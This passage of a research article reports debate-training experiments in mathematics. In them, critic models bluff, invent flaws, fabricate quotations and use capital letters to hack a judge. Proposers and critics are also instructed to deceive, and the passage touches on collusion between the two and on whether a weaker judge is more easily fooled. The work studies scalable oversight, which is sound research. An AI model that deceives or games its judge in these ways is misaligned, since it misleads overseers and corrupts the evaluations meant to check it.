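Late in training, the critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, and this often convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

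Some of the critiques were the kind debate needs. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The proposer found a lower limit for one of the sums and assumed the sum could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that at this limit a cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three positive ones. The objection was correct, and the judge rejected the proposer's answer of about 15.86. The true minimum is about 15.97, close enough that a judge checking only for plausibility could easily have accepted the proposer's answer.

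In another debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of *x* that make three logarithmic expressions a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the proposer had made a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the critic's instructions, in handling sequences that start with zero, but the proposer had already checked that case. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution. The bluff failed because the judge could do the mathematics, and the judge had also been told in its instructions that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

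Word limits also helped restrain the critic. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. This fits the reward formula, because when the judge rejects nearly everything, *a* and *f* are both close to zero, and a correct solution earns barely more than a wrong one. With a limit of 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but accuracy remained stable. The researchers now think a model trained by debate will hack the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

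One drawback of the limits is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. They also leave part of the imbalance in place, because the critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. Kenton and colleagues see some value in this advantage, since it forces the proposer to present an overwhelmingly convincing solution. That argument works for objections about mathematics, but not for the critic's capital letters and demands for a particular verdict, which a proposer can't guard against by being right.

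### When the judge is weaker

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. The critic's valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes.

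The judge was still more reliable over the course of training with a critic than without one, and it was most reliable when the proposer could reply to the critique. With the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. In one debate, the critic urged the judge to examine a derivative closely but didn't name any error. The proposer explained why the derivative was correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

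This result somewhat supports the idea that the critic should not speak last. The replies were less encouraging, since the proposer also began using bold type, capital letters and accusations. With the standard judge, the extra turn made no difference.

Kenton and colleagues write that hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, questions whether the gap between the two models is what matters. Wang trained small models on school mathematics against several judges, without a critic. In one comparison, a judge six times the size of the model it was judging was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge five times the size of the model it was judging. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less thoroughly.

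Wang could not formally separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The weakened-judge experiment can't separate them either, because weakening the judge also widened the gap. If the judge's quality matters more than the gap, developers have good reason to use the best judge available, even for a model that is about to surpass it.

### Instructions to mislead

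Kenton and colleagues also tested players explicitly instructed to deceive. They told the proposer to solve the problem privately, plant one subtle mistake in the visible solution, and finish with a wrong answer. They told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict in every case. With each judge, they trained the deceptive proposer both alone and against an ordinary critic. For the weakened judge, they also paired the deceptive proposer with a deceptive critic.

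At first, both players deceived badly. The proposer made unexplained leaps instead of subtle mistakes, and it sometimes openly wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. One problem asked for the smallest whole number *n* such that *n* and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. The proposer showed that its method gave no solution, then answered 1,024 anyway. The judge eventually noticed that the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. The deceptive critic was vague and pedantic. An experimenter who only prompted these models would have concluded that the judge could handle deception quite well.

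During training, the proposer's accuracy started much lower than usual but climbed to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs. When it trained alone against the weakened judge, it stopped following the instruction about a fifth of the way through, and hacking took over only after that. By the end of training, it behaved indistinguishably from a proposer with normal instructions. The deceptive critic, by contrast, kept inventing arithmetic errors and other flaws, and the weakened judge kept accepting them. The judge's verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer's accuracy still improved about as much.

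The researchers suggest that solving the problem correctly is simply an easier way to win than following the instruction to deceive. This explains the proposer's behaviour, because obeying costs it *a* − *f* on average for every problem it could have solved. The critic faces different incentives:

| Proposer's solution | Honest instructions | Deceptive instructions | Verdict that earns the critic more |
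|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Confirm it | Invent a flaw | Rejection |
| Wrong | Explain the error | Defend it | Rejection |

When a solution is correct, the deceptive instructions and the reward both favor claiming that it has flaws. This happens in three-quarters of debates once the proposer gets three-quarters of problems right. Training should therefore encourage the deceptive critic to invent flaws in correct solutions but discourage it from defending wrong ones. The Honest Broker instructions conflict with the reward only when the solution is correct, which explains why the reward overrode them, as it did the deceptive instructions.

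The run with two deceptive players is also a small test of collusion. If both had followed their instructions, the proposer would have given a wrong answer and the critic would have defended it. Their opposed rewards discouraged this, since the critic received more reward for attacking the answer. But Kenton and colleagues caution that already misaligned models could still collude.

They call prompted deception a relatively mild test. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and this proposer often failed to follow its instructions to deceive, so it still gave some right answers for training to reinforce. A model that had learned to deceive might give far fewer. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that further training only slowly reduced misbehaviour instilled by earlier training, and did so even more slowly when the judge was weak.

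### Paying the critic for the truth

If the critic lies because of its reward, one possible fix is to reward it for true verdicts instead. Kenton and colleagues tried this in two ways, using the true answers and a proposer that was no longer being trained. In the first, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, they rewarded it when the judge reached the right verdict, so it had to support correct solutions and refute wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

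The critic could therefore recognise correct solutions but struggled to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdicts were too hard to change. The rules may have added to the difficulty, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Even after the critic exposes a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself before it can reject the answer.

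This limits how much an honest critic could achieve with the same judge. The truth advantage depends partly on whether the judge responds to good arguments, so a critic doesn't automatically gain from being willing to tell the truth. The method could not replace debate anyway, because it needs an answer key.

A less drastic change is to let the critic agree without losing, much as Elasky and colleagues did with their prompted critics. But in preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, neither debates that allowed draws nor debates against a fixed existing model did better than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. That conclusion conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N result, perhaps because selection put much less pressure on the proposer, but the preliminary runs are weak evidence.

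### Why the two experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues report that debate reduced judge hacking, while the Qwen experiment, which had a similar design, showed hacking getting worse as the proposer improved. They attribute the difference mainly to the task. They say that Qwen3-30B had largely mastered the MATH problems before training, both as a solver and as a judge. In their view, this led the other group to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own model had room to improve in both roles. They also point to their use of more capable models and to their updating all of the model's weights.

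The reward formula suggests how an easy task could produce a dishonest critic. When nearly every solution is correct, the critic has few real errors to find and can earn most of its reward only by turning the judge against correct solutions. Cutting the reasoning short leaves more errors to find, but it also makes the critic worse at finding them, whereas using harsh language requires no reasoning.

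Word limits may explain at least as much. A critique of 768 tokens can run to more than 500 words, several times the highest limit Kenton and colleagues set in their main runs. When they removed their limits, their critic also hacked the judge and won almost every debate, so the experiments agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest.

Another difference is that the Qwen proposer kept improving when trained against the judge alone, so debate had no collapse in accuracy to prevent. In the Google DeepMind experiment, accuracy did collapse without a critic. This was the main problem, and preventing it was debate's largest benefit. Longer training or harder problems might have caused the same collapse in the Qwen models. Repeating the Qwen experiment with critiques of at most 150 words, and then with harder problems, would show how much each difference matters.
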